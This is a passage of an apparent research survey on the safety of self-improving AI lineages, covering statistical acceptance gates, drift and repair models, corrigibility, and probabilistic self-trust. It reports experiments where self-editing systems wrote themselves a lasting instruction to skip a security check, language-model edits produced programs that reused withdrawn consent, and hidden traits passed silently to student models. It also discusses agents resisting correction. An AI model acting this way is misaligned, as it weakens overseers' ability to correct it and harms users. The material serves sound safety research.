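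$$\Pr(H_k\cap A_k)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_{H_k}\Pr(A_k\mid\mathcal{G}_k)\big]\le\mathbb{E}[\alpha_k].$$

Adding over all the tests gives

$$\Pr(\text{any false commitment})\;\le\;\sum_k\mathbb{E}[\alpha_k]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k\alpha_k\Big]\;\le\;\delta.$$

This is the union bound that Lu used, in a form that lets the developer choose each allowance after seeing earlier results, as long as the total never exceeds $\delta$. The bound holds even if every candidate is bad, so the developer doesn't need to estimate what share of them are.

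The proof depends on several conditions:

- The developer draws the test cases after freezing the candidate, and in such a way that a candidate that is no better has no expected advantage on them.
- Failed and interrupted tests use up their allowances too, and restarting the system doesn't refill the budget.
- The machine installs exactly the version that it tested.
- No candidate can alter the scoring code, the test data, the acceptance rule or the record of the budget.

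The last condition prevents the system from modifying its own verifier, whereas Schmidhuber's machine could rewrite its own proof searcher. Wu and colleagues say that any change to the verifier needs a separate argument. A lineage that follows their protocol therefore keeps the same verifier in every generation, and every generation shares any flaw in it. The theorem assumes that the verifier's protection works, even against candidates much more capable than the developer who set it up.

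### A better average can hide a catastrophe

A false commitment occurs when the gate accepts a candidate that does not improve the average score. As with Schmidhuber's expected reward, an average can rise while safety gets worse. Suppose the incumbent scores 0.80 on every task. A candidate scores 0.85, except on one task in a million, where it does something disastrous and scores 0. The disaster lowers the candidate's average by less than a millionth, so the candidate is an improvement by this measure and the gate correctly accepts it. Wu and colleagues state that their result does not bound catastrophic losses.

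The gate can also be too strict. Accepting a candidate that performs exactly as well as the incumbent does no harm, but it counts as a false commitment. This matters if a developer uses the gate for safety, scoring each case 1 if the system handles it safely and 0 if it doesn't. A perfectly safe incumbent averages 1, which no candidate can beat. Every acceptance would then be a false commitment, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the gate would never accept any candidate.

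### What the gate costs

Wu and colleagues tried the gate on a small problem where they knew the right answers. The system computed 36 integrals numerically, and its score was the share that it got right to within a set tolerance. A candidate differed from the incumbent only in how many intervals it divided each integral into. The researchers simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds for each way of choosing candidates, and these were the results at the looser of two tolerances:

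| Rule for accepting a candidate | Runs with a false commitment | Final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does better on eight random test cases | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| It also passes a test with a fixed allowance of 0.05 | none observed | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| It also passes a test with a shrinking allowance | none observed | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | none | 47.2% | 0 |

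The shrinking budget took about 8.9 times as many comparisons as the quick screening on eight cases. The screening made many mistakes, and every run with a false commitment included at least one change that lowered the true score. But the fixed allowance prevented these mistakes just as well, with slightly fewer comparisons. The experiment is good evidence for testing candidates on fresh data, but no evidence that shrinking the allowance helps. With no errors in 2,000 runs, the true error rate could still be about 0.2%. At the stricter tolerance, screening alone made no false commitments and reached the same final score as the gate with less than a third of the comparisons.

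Wu and colleagues then simulated candidates whose true effects were sometimes positive, sometimes zero and sometimes negative. Here the shrinking budget did reduce false commitments, from 3.4–4.0% of runs with the fixed allowance to 0.15–0.2%. Nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect. With the fixed allowance, at most one run in 2,000 in each setting accepted a harmful change, so there was little harm to prevent.

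The shrinking budget also improved the system less in all four settings. When the largest available gain was 0.10, runs with the shrinking budget averaged about 0.3 accepted useful changes, against 1.3 with the fixed allowance, and their final score was about a quarter as high. A candidate with a true gain of 0.10 had a 29% chance of passing the confirmation test at the fixed allowance, but only a 5% chance at the shrinking budget's allowance for the tenth test.

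Some of this loss came from the bet Wu and colleagues chose, which is poor at detecting small gains. But they calculated that no test limited to 512 observations could have detected that gain more than about 15% of the time at the tenth allowance. Accepting a small improvement takes more evidence as the allowance shrinks, and under some conditions a gate of this kind accepts only finitely many changes even if it runs forever.

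Wu and colleagues demonstrated the protocol on a real learning system, an image classifier, in two tests. The candidates were copies of the classifier that had trained further at different learning rates. The demonstration replaced the betting with a simpler test, which counted the images that only the candidate or only the incumbent classified correctly. In the first test, on 25,000 randomly drawn images, only the candidate was right on 3,941 and only the incumbent on 954, so the gate installed the candidate. The next candidate had looked slightly better during development, but in its test the counts were 401 for the candidate and 405 for the incumbent, so the gate kept the incumbent. The demonstration shows that the protocol can run on a learning system, but two tests are far too few to measure how often it errs.

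### Slightly worse each time

A gate that demands strict improvement rejects successors that are equally safe. The obvious remedy is to accept a candidate that is "not much worse" than the incumbent. Drug regulators have long used such tests, called non-inferiority tests, and know that they can allow a gradual decline called bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last one approved, a series of approvals can end with a drug much worse than the first.

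Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same problem in diagnostic software that its manufacturer keeps updating. They measured each version by its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. They counted an update as acceptable if neither measure falls by more than 5 percentage points and at least one rises.

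In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse than the current one on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two measures taking turns. Each proposal was therefore an acceptable replacement for the current version. But two such updates in a row leave both measures 1.25 points lower, and nothing stops the decline from continuing. In another simulation, the proposals improved steadily for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. Feng and colleagues compared several approval policies, with these average results for the sensitivity of the final version:

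| Each new version must be acceptable compared with | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Its predecessor | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the steady-decline simulation, testing against the predecessor let the software lose more than 7 points of sensitivity and nearly as much specificity. Testing against the original largely prevented this, but it failed once the software had improved. A version far better than the original can lose nearly all its gains and still compare well with the original, so this policy approved about 42 updates and let performance swing up and down. Comparing each proposal with every approved version did well in both simulations.

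The steady decline is a problem for any argument that multiplies $1-\varepsilon_n$ along a lineage. If the property is "not much worse than the predecessor", every $\varepsilon_n$ can be zero while the lineage deteriorates without limit. The bounds need a property that means the same thing in every generation, such as "at most 5 points worse than the original". If the tests compare neighbouring generations, both the error chances and the tolerated losses have to shrink. Suppose generation $n$ may score at most $m_n$ points below its predecessor, and the test errs with chance at most $\alpha_n$. Then with probability at least $1-\sum\alpha_n$, no generation is more than $\sum m_n$ points below the original. A constant tolerance of 5 points allows a loss of 50 points in ten updates, whereas tolerances of 2.5, 1.25, 0.625 and so on never allow more than 5 in total.

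For a safety property that sets a fixed minimum, testing against the original is less of a mistake than the table suggests. Software that loses its earlier gains is disappointing, but it still meets the standard that justified launching it. This assumes that the original was safe and would still be safe in the conditions its successors face.

Changing conditions also undermine the tests. Feng and colleagues simulated versions whose performance rose and fell over time, so that a proposal could look better than the current version in some periods while being worse on average. Testing against every approved version gave an average sensitivity of about 69% over the whole run, compared with 71% for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that such procedures control the error rate only if all the data over the whole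 period are independent draws from the same distribution. Splitting the risk budget more finely doesn't help when conditions change, because the allowances no longer bound the chance of error.

The policy of testing against every approved version also had an error budget, but old tests stopped counting against it after about fifteen rounds. The policy limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of that length, which could allow about two over 150 rounds. A window covering every round would give a lifetime guarantee, but Feng and colleagues found that such a policy soon has too little of its budget left to approve much. They suggested a full review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

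### Limiting the proportion of bad updates

Another way to get more updates through is to tolerate some bad ones. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, designed a gate called TRUST that limits the expected proportion of accepted updates that are bad. Let $R$ be the number of updates that the gate accepts over a run, and $F$ the number of those that lower the true score by at least some tolerated amount. Gao and colleagues call the following quantity the false evolution rate:

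$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{F}{\max(R,1)}\right].$$

TRUST also measures evidence by a gambler's winnings, but it makes the allowance for each test more lenient as accepted updates accumulate. After nine acceptances, the same share of the budget gives an allowance ten times as large as at the start, up to a cap. This makes sense when the aim is to limit the proportion of accepted updates that are bad, because one bad update among ten adds only a tenth to it. A language model also allocates more of the budget to proposals it considers promising. The guarantee holds even if the model's judgement is poor, but it relies on an assumption about how much reusing the same test cases inflates a candidate's results.

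Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with other gates on two question-answering benchmarks and a programming benchmark. The systems under test edited their own prompts, memory and workflows over 30 rounds, but left the underlying language model alone. These are averages over three benchmarks and two language models, with five runs of each combination:

| Gate | Gain in score | Accepted updates that were not improvements |
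|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher test score | 23.6 points | 45.6% |
| Limit the error chance in each round separately | 22.4 points | 1.1% |
| Limit the chance of any error, Hoeffding test | 2.8 points | 0% |
| Limit the chance of any error, Bernstein test | 0 points | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% |

Both gates that limited the chance of any error came from Wu and colleagues. One accepted three updates in all its runs, and the other accepted none. The Hoeffding and Bernstein tests, which are standard ways of bounding an average, need a lot of data. With the 200 test cases available for each benchmark and an allowance of 0.025, the Hoeffding test accepts a candidate only if it scores more than 19 points higher than the incumbent. So the comparison shows how little these tests can do with 200 cases, and a gate with more data or a more sensitive test might do much better.

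TRUST's error rate in the experiment was also much lower than its guaranteed limit. Gao and colleagues set that limit at 30% of accepted updates, and counted an update as bad only if it lowered the true score by at least 10 points. The 2.8% in the table is a stricter count, which includes every update that failed to improve the score. The averages and standard errors imply that these updates all occurred in two of the 30 runs, where the scores never fell by more than about 1.4 points.

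### When one failure is final

Even in this experiment, the proportion of bad updates differs from the chance that a run contains one. Two of the 30 runs did, which is about 7%, more than twice the 2.8% in the table. The 7% is the relevant figure for a lineage that can't survive a single failure. The gap can be far larger. For example, a gate that always accepts 99 good successors and then one that destroys everything has a false evolution rate of 1% and a survival probability of zero.

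A limit on the proportion does imply some limit on the chance of any failure. If a run accepts at most $T$ updates and at least one is bad, then the bad proportion is at least $1/T$. It follows that

$$\Pr(\text{at least one bad update})\;\le\;T\times\text{false evolution rate}.$$

The gate with 99 good successors and one fatal one reaches this bound exactly, so no better general bound is possible. With 30 rounds and a rate of 30%, the bound is 9, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. To guarantee at most a 1% chance of any bad update in 30 rounds, the developer would have to cap the rate at one in 3,000. The cap would also have to keep falling as the number of rounds grew, which brings back the shrinking allowances that TRUST was meant to relax.

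Making tests more lenient after past successes is also wrong when a failure is final. Nine good updates reduce a bad tenth one's effect on the average, but they don't reduce the harm from a catastrophe. They may be evidence that the process producing the updates is reliable, which could justify a lower estimate of the next successor's risk. But TRUST's rule raises the allowance because the number of acceptances has grown, whatever the chance that the next update is bad.

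Limiting the proportion of bad updates is sensible when good updates can make up for bad ones. Feng and colleagues give a simple case where each update raises or lowers performance by one unit. If fewer than half of the approved updates are bad, the current version is no worse than the original, and the poor performance of an earlier version doesn't harm a patient using the current one. The same reasoning applies to a safety property in a lineage only if a later generation can restore the property after an earlier one has lost it, and if the loss does no permanent damage in the meantime.

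## The view that successors can repair inherited errors

Each generation can make some mistakes without the lineage failing, if later generations can find and fix them before they do permanent damage. The safety property then has to concern irreversible failure, such as a catastrophe or the loss of any means of correcting the lineage, while a flaw that a successor could still repair counts only as drift.

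### Risk that can fall as well as rise

In a 2013 forum discussion of Yudkowsky's case for proof, Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, argued that logic is not the only way to get a guarantee that lasts for a billion self-modifications. He would first try a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Steps towards failure would be balanced, on average, by steps away from it, so the total risk could stay bounded for a very long time, even with some randomness in every generation.

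Benja Fallenstein, another participant, tried to make this precise. Give the lineage a quality score $X_t$ between 0 and 1, which reaches 0 only in a catastrophe and then stays there. Let $I_t$ be everything known at generation $t$, and suppose that the score never falls in expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}[X_{t+1}\mid I_t]\;\ge\;X_t.$$

Applying this repeatedly shows that the expected score at any later generation $s$ is also at least $X_t$. Since the score is never above 1, its expected value can't exceed the chance that it is above 0. So

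$$X_t\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[X_s\mid I_t]\;\le\;\Pr(X_s>0\mid I_t).$$

The right-hand side is the chance that the lineage hasn't failed by generation $s$. The bound is the same for every $s$, so the chance of never failing is also at least $X_t$. A lineage that starts with a score of 0.99 has at least a 99% chance of never failing.

For example, suppose the score rises or falls by 0.01 with equal probability in each generation, and stops changing if it reaches 0 or 1. A score that starts at 0.99 has exactly a 1% chance of ending at 0, though it may take many generations to stop.

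The condition is harder to meet than it looks. A lineage with a score of 1 must have no chance of ever failing, because the score can't rise to make up for a possible fall. Suppose generation $n$ fails with chance $\varepsilon_n$, and the score otherwise rises just enough to keep the expectation level. After $N$ safe generations, a score that began at 0.99 has become

$$\frac{0.99}{\prod_{n=1}^{N}(1-\varepsilon_n)}.$$

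This can't exceed 1, so the product must never fall below 0.99. The $\varepsilon_n$ must therefore have a small, finite sum, the same condition as in the argument without martingales.

Fallenstein objected that the proposal mostly restates the goal, a good chance of never failing, without explaining how to reach it. The mathematics supports this objection, because for any lineage, the chance of never failing, given everything known so far, is itself a score that satisfies the condition. So a suitable score starting at 0.99 exists exactly when the lineage has at least a 99% chance of never failing.

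Steinhardt still thought the restatement was useful because it suggests a quantity to control. He imagined one that combines the risk to humanity with the agent's information about the world and about what people want. The agent would act only if this quantity didn't get worse in expectation, so it could take a small risk now if it expected to learn something that would reduce later risks by at least as much. This is more specific than asking for a low total risk because it gives the agent a rule for each decision. But the discussion didn't include a way to measure the quantity in a real system.

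### Agents that help correct their successors

Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, gave a reason to expect successors to move away from failure. He calls an agent corrigible if it helps its overseers notice and correct its mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing, and remain in control. An ordinary agent prefers successors that share its own preferences. If those preferences are slightly wrong, the successors will inherit the error and may add more. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the *overseer's* preferences. Even if it understands those preferences only roughly, it knows that the overseer would like the next agent to understand them better.

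So a slightly wrong agent would tend to build a less wrong one. Christiano thinks a lineage of corrigible agents would be like someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small sideways step leads back to the middle. He compares the usual picture of a lineage to walking along a balance beam, with the risk of falling off at any moment. The region from which agents improve in this way is a basin of attraction, and he expects it to be broad. A developer could then treat failures as separate events, each large enough to push a lineage out of the basin, and wouldn't have to worry about every slight imperfection.

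The argument depends on why the agent accepts correction. Christiano means an agent that switches off when told to because the overseer wants it to at that moment. An agent that accepts correction only as a means to long-term goals it shares with the overseer is much less robust. If its version of those goals is slightly wrong, it and the overseer become adversaries, and it has a reason to resist correction.

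Christiano also concedes that some small changes to an agent would push it out of the basin, and that the developer has to find a design whose likely errors would not. He expects agents to learn corrigibility from human supervision, but accepts that learned corrigibility can't by itself protect against failures of the learning process. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky worried that an AI could seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then behave in unforeseen ways once it is smarter. Christiano replied that this worry treats corrigibility as a principle the agent explicitly considers, whereas he expects it to shape how the agent reasons. He also argues that a smarter agent should be better at predicting what its overseer would object to. That would make it more capable of being corrigible, but it might not use its predictions that way.

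A forum commenter compared the basin to a space probe that can receive new software by radio. Engineers can change almost anything about the probe as long as it still obeys the radio, including the programming language it accepts. But if they send software that breaks the receiver, they can't send a repair. In this comparison, the lineage returns to the middle of the basin because its overseers correct it, and they can do that only while it still accepts their corrections.

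*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) also points out that successors could converge on an overseer's distorted preferences. For the outcome to be good, people and AIs together would also have to converge on the right values from that distorted start. If successors converge only on the overseer's preferences, every generation could faithfully correct its predecessor's misunderstandings and still share the overseer's mistake.

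### Several copies voting

Christiano's other proposal uses redundancy. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagines many copies of himself working together, each of which has an urge to destroy the world on one day in a million. He uses the term "reliability amplification" for the problem of combining such copies into a group more reliable than any member. In his simplest scheme, three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each then votes for every action it approves of, and the group takes one of those with the most votes.

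Ordinary majority voting shows what this could achieve. Suppose each copy is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. At least two of the three are wrong with probability

$$3\,(0.01)^2(0.99)+(0.01)^3\approx 0.0003,$$

or about 0.03%. Voting has cut the error rate by a factor of more than 30.

Copies of one program are unlikely to err independently. Suppose each still errs 1% of the time, but on 0.1% of occasions a shared flaw makes all three wrong together. The chance of a wrong majority is then about 0.12%, four times as high as with independent errors. If the shared flaw causes half of each copy's errors, the chance is about 0.51%, and if it causes all of them, voting doesn't help at all. A thousand copies would outvote nearly all the independent errors but none of the shared ones. Voting can even increase the error rate. If three copies each err 1% of the time, and errors always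 occur in exactly two copies at once, the majority is wrong 1.5% of the time. After discussing the independent case, Christiano considers situations that could corrupt many copies at once.

The scheme has other requirements too:

- The good copies must be able to recognize good proposals. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies can't agree on which are good, their votes may not reduce a 1% error rate at all.
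- The copies must have similar abilities, because one malicious copy that is much cleverer than the others could persuade them.
- Over a series of decisions, the copies need a plan that all of them can carry on. Otherwise the group depends on whichever copy proposed the plan, and loses its protection if that copy goes wrong.

Christiano wanted this extra reliability because his method builds stronger agents by combining many calls to a weaker one, which makes errors more likely. If a decision depends on ten calls, and each independently has a 1% chance of spoiling it, the decision goes wrong nearly 10% of the time. Voting therefore has to remove errors faster than combining calls adds them.

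Suppose each generation replaces every call with a majority vote among three independent copies, then combines ten of these votes to make the next agent. An error rate of 1% falls to about 0.3%, then 0.03%, then 0.0002%, and the rates add up to about 1.3% even if the process never ends. But an error rate of 5% rises to about 7%, then 13%, then 39%. Error rates fall over generations if they start below about 3.5% and rise if they start above it. So repair can make error rates shrink fast enough to keep their sum bounded over an endless lineage, if the starting rate is low enough and the errors stay independent. Christiano notes that the reliability of the human overseer and of the learning method limits how far the rate can fall, and once it stops falling, the sum grows without bound.

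### What repair does to the arithmetic

In an illustrative model, a lineage is sound, drifted or failed. In each generation, a sound lineage has a 1% chance of drifting. A drifted lineage has a 50% chance of repair and a 0.1% chance of irreversible failure, and otherwise stays drifted.

Each period of drift ends in either repair or failure, and the chance that it ends in failure is $0.001/(0.5+0.001)$, or about one in 500. A lineage spends about 100 generations sound and then about two drifted, so 10,000 generations contain about 98 periods of drift. The expected number of failures is about $98/500\approx 0.196$, which gives

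$$\Pr(\text{failure within 10,000 generations})\;\approx\;1-e^{-0.196}\;\approx\;18\%.$$

This table gives the result for other repair rates, with everything else unchanged:

| Chance of repair per drifted generation | Lineages lost within 10,000 generations |
|---|---|
| None | more than 99.9% |
| 3% | about 91% |
| 50% | about 18% |
| 99.9% | about 9% |

The first improvements in repair help a great deal, but later ones help much less. Even if nearly every drifted lineage recovers in the next generation, 9% are lost, because some fail before anyone can repair them. At that point a developer would do better to prevent drift or make it less dangerous.

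No fixed repair rate keeps an endless lineage safe forever. With a 50% chance of repair, half of all lineages are lost after about 35,000 generations, and eventually all of them are. The chance that such a lineage never fails is zero, so in Fallenstein's terms, no score above 0 meets the condition for it.

The rates must still keep improving for a lineage to have a positive chance of lasting forever, but repair lets them improve more slowly. With repair, a lineage fails only if it drifts and then fails before it is repaired, so its risk in each generation depends on the product of two chances. Suppose the chance of drifting at generation $n$ is $0.01/n$ and the chance of failure while drifted is $0.001/n$. Neither series has a finite sum. But with a 50% chance of repair in each generation, the risk from drift that begins at generation $n$ is roughly $0.00002/n^2$, which adds up to about 0.003%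 over all generations.

These results assume that the chance of repair stays the same however long the lineage has drifted, and that the flaw doesn't damage the lineage's ability to repair itself. A flaw in the part of the system that looks for flaws would violate both assumptions.

### Repair in a controlled experiment

The permission-checking programs that Zhang and colleagues studied show how repair worked over several generations. In one task, a program needed a simulated user's consent before acting. A language model edited the program to make it use fewer resources, proposing two new versions in each generation. The tests covered four of eight kinds of situation for the first three generations, and all eight from generation 4. After each round of tests, the system installed the passing version that used the fewest resources, counting the current program as a candidate. If none passed,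 the current program kept running.

In 60 of the 61 recorded moves from a safe program to an unsafe one, the new program also used fewer resources. A typical unsafe program stored the user's consent and reused it without checking whether the user had since withdrawn it. In one recorded repair, a language model added that check, which stopped the unauthorized actions but raised resource use on a short test from 16 units to 50.

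Zhang and colleagues compared editing the current program with going back to the original, correct program and editing that. They followed 72 consent lineages of each kind for 12 generations, starting from correct programs. In a separate experiment, they took 42 programs that had already failed and gave language models six generations to repair them:

| | Editing the current program | Editing the original program |
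|---|---|---|
| Consent lineages that were ever unsafe, of 72 | 61 | 63 |
| Consent lineages unsafe at the end, of 72 | 48 | 7 |
| Failed programs still unsafe after six generations, of 42 | 14 | 1 |

Going back to the original greatly improved recovery, but it didn't reduce the number of lineages that became unsafe, which was 63 with it and 61 without it. This is a large benefit if the unauthorized actions did no lasting harm, but no benefit if even one was catastrophic. The advantage was also smaller for better editors. When GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each worked on the same 42 programs, at most one was still unsafe at the end, whether or not they went back to the original.

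The repair rate varied widely between language models. In a follow-up, three models each edited the current program in 66 lineages. The system never installed an unsafe program from GPT-5.6 Sol. It installed unsafe programs from Sonnet in 39 lineages, but all 66 ended correctly, and 76 of the 77 unsafe generations came before the full tests began. With Qwen3 Coder, 45 lineages became unsafe and 33 were still unsafe at the end. After the full tests began, Qwen's unsafe lineages became safe in at most about 3% of generations, although the tests had identified the problem. The lineages came from only 36 starting programs, so the counts are less informative than their size suggests. Even so, a developer who assumed Sonnet's repair rate for a lineage edited by Qwen would greatly overestimate its safety.

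A repair can also exist without anyone using it. Zhang and colleagues ran 48 searches that kept an archive of earlier programs, and introduced a new permission rule after eight edits. When the system ranked programs by their old test scores, it still chose an unsafe one in 22 searches after 100 edits, even though each of those archives contained a correct program. Rescoring the archive under the new rule fixed all 22 on the original tests. On harder tests not used in the search, three of the 48 rescored searches still ended with an unsafe program after 60 edits, compared with 25 of the 48 that used old scores.

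Repairs didn't always last. On the harder tests, one search that used up-to-date scores was correct after 20 edits, unsafe after 63, correct after 68 and unsafe again after 93. The program was different each time, so the second failure came from a new error, as in a lineage of AIs that drifts, recovers and drifts again.

The most effective protection was to stop running programs that failed the tests. In the main experiment, which covered four kinds of task, one rule replaced a failing program with an earlier one that passed the current tests, or paused the system if there was none. All 288 lineages under this rule stayed fully correct and still saved about 43% of running costs on average, excluding testing. In the drift-and-repair model, pausing makes a drifted system less likely to fail. This can help more than faster repair, but only for flaws the tests detect.

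The original program and the language models that did the editing never changed. Only the researchers changed the tests and rules, so no lineage could weaken its own standards. The system therefore always had a reliable reference for comparison. This is good evidence that an outside reference can keep a changing program safe, but weak evidence about Christiano's lineage, in which the successors themselves make the repairs.

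### Flaws that successors inherit unseen

Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which the system could also change how it improved itself. The researchers gave it tasks that rewarded ignoring a standard security check on websites. The system wrote itself a lasting instruction to skip the check, which its successors inherited. Further rounds of improvement on tasks without that reward didn't repair the flaw, and the successors kept writing insecure code for ordinary tasks. Pu and colleagues also cite a survey that found little evidence of repair across successors.

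Related systems can share a flaw without having inherited it. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that descendants may share a failure because they were exposed to the same conditions. To tell whether a flaw was inherited, researchers have to trace where each change came from and test the descendants separately. This matters for repair because correcting a parent won't help a successor that would acquire the same flaw from its surroundings.

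The written instruction was at least something that a person could find and delete. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a kind of inheritance that is much harder to see, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated and extended the experiments:

1. The researchers tell a "teacher" language model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
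2. They discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They train a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without telling it anything about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats far more often than it did before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in an open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Nief and colleagues found it for more animals in Qwen. They also found it in Gemma 3, as another group had, but not in Llama 3.1.

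They also found subliminal learning to be fragile. It appeared when they trained the students by LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. The effect depended heavily on the size of the addition, called its rank. Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in about 50% at rank 32 but only 10% at rank 512. When the researchers trained the whole model, the effect disappeared. They conclude that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA, which seems right for the open models they tested. The results for OpenAI's models are harder to explain because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes them.

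The effect also depended on the student's opening instructions. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen with an instruction that called it ChatGPT. The trained model mentioned wolves in about 98% of its answers when given that instruction, but in less than 1% when given its usual one, which calls it Qwen. Someone who tested this student only with its usual instruction would conclude that it had inherited nothing and needed no repair.

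These experiments tested a harmless trait, liking wolves, and covered only one step from teacher to student, so they don't show how long a dangerous trait would last in a lineage. Because the trait is so fragile, a change of training method might remove it by accident. But a successor can't deliberately repair a flaw it fails to detect, and several students trained on the same teacher's data could share the flaw and outvote a student without it.

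## Whether an agent can trust its own probabilities about its successors

When a commenter proposed the $\varepsilon_n$, Payor asked where the probabilities would come from. He agreed that a high probability of safety may well be a realistic standard for a chain of trust. But he asked what reason anyone has to think the probabilities are sensible about safety in particular, and how their builders made them so. Such a reason is called grounding, and an agent's beliefs can be perfectly consistent without it.

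Payor also doubted that his technical problem called for probabilities. He thinks people can get anything to work in logic that they can get to work with probabilistic reasoning, although some pieces are still missing. Demski, by contrast, lost interest in proof-based tiling because he expects probabilistic results to be strong enough, with less suspicious-looking solutions. Payor's construction also depends on an assumption, since whoever launches his bot has to believe the theory $T$. But people have far better reasons to believe the axioms of arithmetic than to believe any set of probabilities about machines that don't exist yet.

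We need to know whether an agent can reason about its probabilities without contradicting itself before we ask whether they are right. Researchers know more about the first question than the second.

### Almost knowing one's own beliefs

A sufficiently expressive language can't contain its own definition of truth. If it did, someone could write a sentence that is true exactly when it isn't true. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a loophole found by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, who described it in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. They gave the language a symbol for the reasoner's own probabilities instead of a symbol for truth. They showed that the probabilities can satisfy a reflection principle, for every sentence $\varphi$ and all fractions $a$ and $b$:

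$$a<P(\varphi)<b\;\Rightarrow\;P\big(a<P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)<b\big)=1.$$

The $P$ with the corner quotes is a symbol in the reasoner's language, and the other $P$s are the reasoner's actual probabilities. If the reasoner gives $\varphi$ a probability strictly between 0.6 and 0.7, the reasoner is certain that its probability for $\varphi$ is in that range.

To see why the inequalities have to be strict, let $G$ be the sentence "my probability for $G$ is below 0.8". If the reasoner's probability for $G$ is 0.7, it is certain that this probability is below 0.8 and therefore certain of $G$, so the probability should have been 1. If the probability is 0.9, the reasoner is certain that $G$ is false, so the probability should have been 0. The only possibility left is exactly 0.8.

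A reasoner that knew its probability for $G$ was exactly 0.8 would conclude that $G$ is false, and the contradiction would return. But under the principle, it knows only that the probability is between 0.799 and 0.801, or between any closer limits on either side of 0.8. It never learns whether the probability is slightly below 0.8, and it assigns an 80% chance that it is. This slight imprecision about itself lets the reasoner avoid the paradox.

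Yudkowsky conceded in his post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that the proof doesn't show how to compute the probabilities. A commenter under the post objected that the paper also doesn't show that the language can define them, and that the reflection principle has no real force unless it can. Both points matter because a real agent has to act on probabilities it can compute, and its statements about its own probabilities have to refer to those same numbers.

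### Where Löb's proof breaks

In 2013, Armstrong examined whether Löb's theorem still applies to reasoners of this kind. The usual proof relies on the rule that if a theory proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. Armstrong used a looser rule for probabilities. If a sentence has a probability of at least $1-a$, the system is nearly certain that the sentence's probability is at least $1-a-f$, where $f$ can be arbitrarily small but not zero.

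Suppose the system can prove that $Q$ is true if $Q$ has a probability of at least 90%. An attempt to derive $Q$ in Löb's way goes as follows:

1. Construct a sentence $L$ that is equivalent to "if $L$ has a probability of at least 95%, then $Q$".
2. Suppose that $L$ has a probability of at least 96%. By the looser rule, with a slack of one percentage point, the system is nearly certain that $L$ has a probability of at least 95%.
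3. The system now gives a high probability both to $L$ and to the condition in $L$, so it gives $Q$ a probability of at least 90%.
4. By the starting assumption, $Q$ is true.

This proves "if $L$ has a probability of at least 96%, then $Q$". The ordinary proof derives $L$ itself at this step, and $Q$ soon follows. Here, the threshold is 96% in the proved sentence but 95% in $L$. A smaller slack would lower the proved threshold to 95.1% or 95.0001%, but never to 95%, so the proof can't continue.

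Another proof could still exist, so Armstrong gave a counterexample. Let $F$ be a contradiction. The system can prove that $F$ is false. If it also knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add to one, it can prove that $F$ has a probability below 1%. It can therefore prove "if $F$ has a probability of at least 90%, then $F$", because the condition never holds. If Löb's theorem applied to probabilities, the system could then prove $F$. So the probabilistic version of the theorem must fail for any consistent system of this kind.

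This removes the obstacle to trust but doesn't give an agent a reason to trust. Armstrong thought that agents could then trust future copies without using weaker and weaker theories, if someone could find probabilities that are both well defined and computable, which he called a non-trivial task. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* points out a drawback, which is that some results about how agents could cooperate depend on Löb's theorem and don't carry over directly to probabilistic beliefs.

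A sensible way for an agent to trust its own probabilities is to give at least 90% now to any claim that it learns it will give 90% after more thought. It shouldn't believe that every claim it considers 90% likely is true.

### Trusting one's later beliefs

Payor's best candidate for a computable distribution with some grounding was logical induction, although he didn't consider it practical. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what computer programs will do, and revises them every day. The paper treats these probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process outputs new theorems.

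The algorithm simulates traders and sets its prices, which serve as its probabilities, so that no trader with a strategy computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If the prices kept being wrong in the same simple way, some trader could profit from the error forever, so such errors must fade away. For example, if the late digits of $\pi$ are hard to predict, the algorithm learns to assign a probability of about 10% to "the $n$th digit of $\pi$ is a 7" for large $n$.

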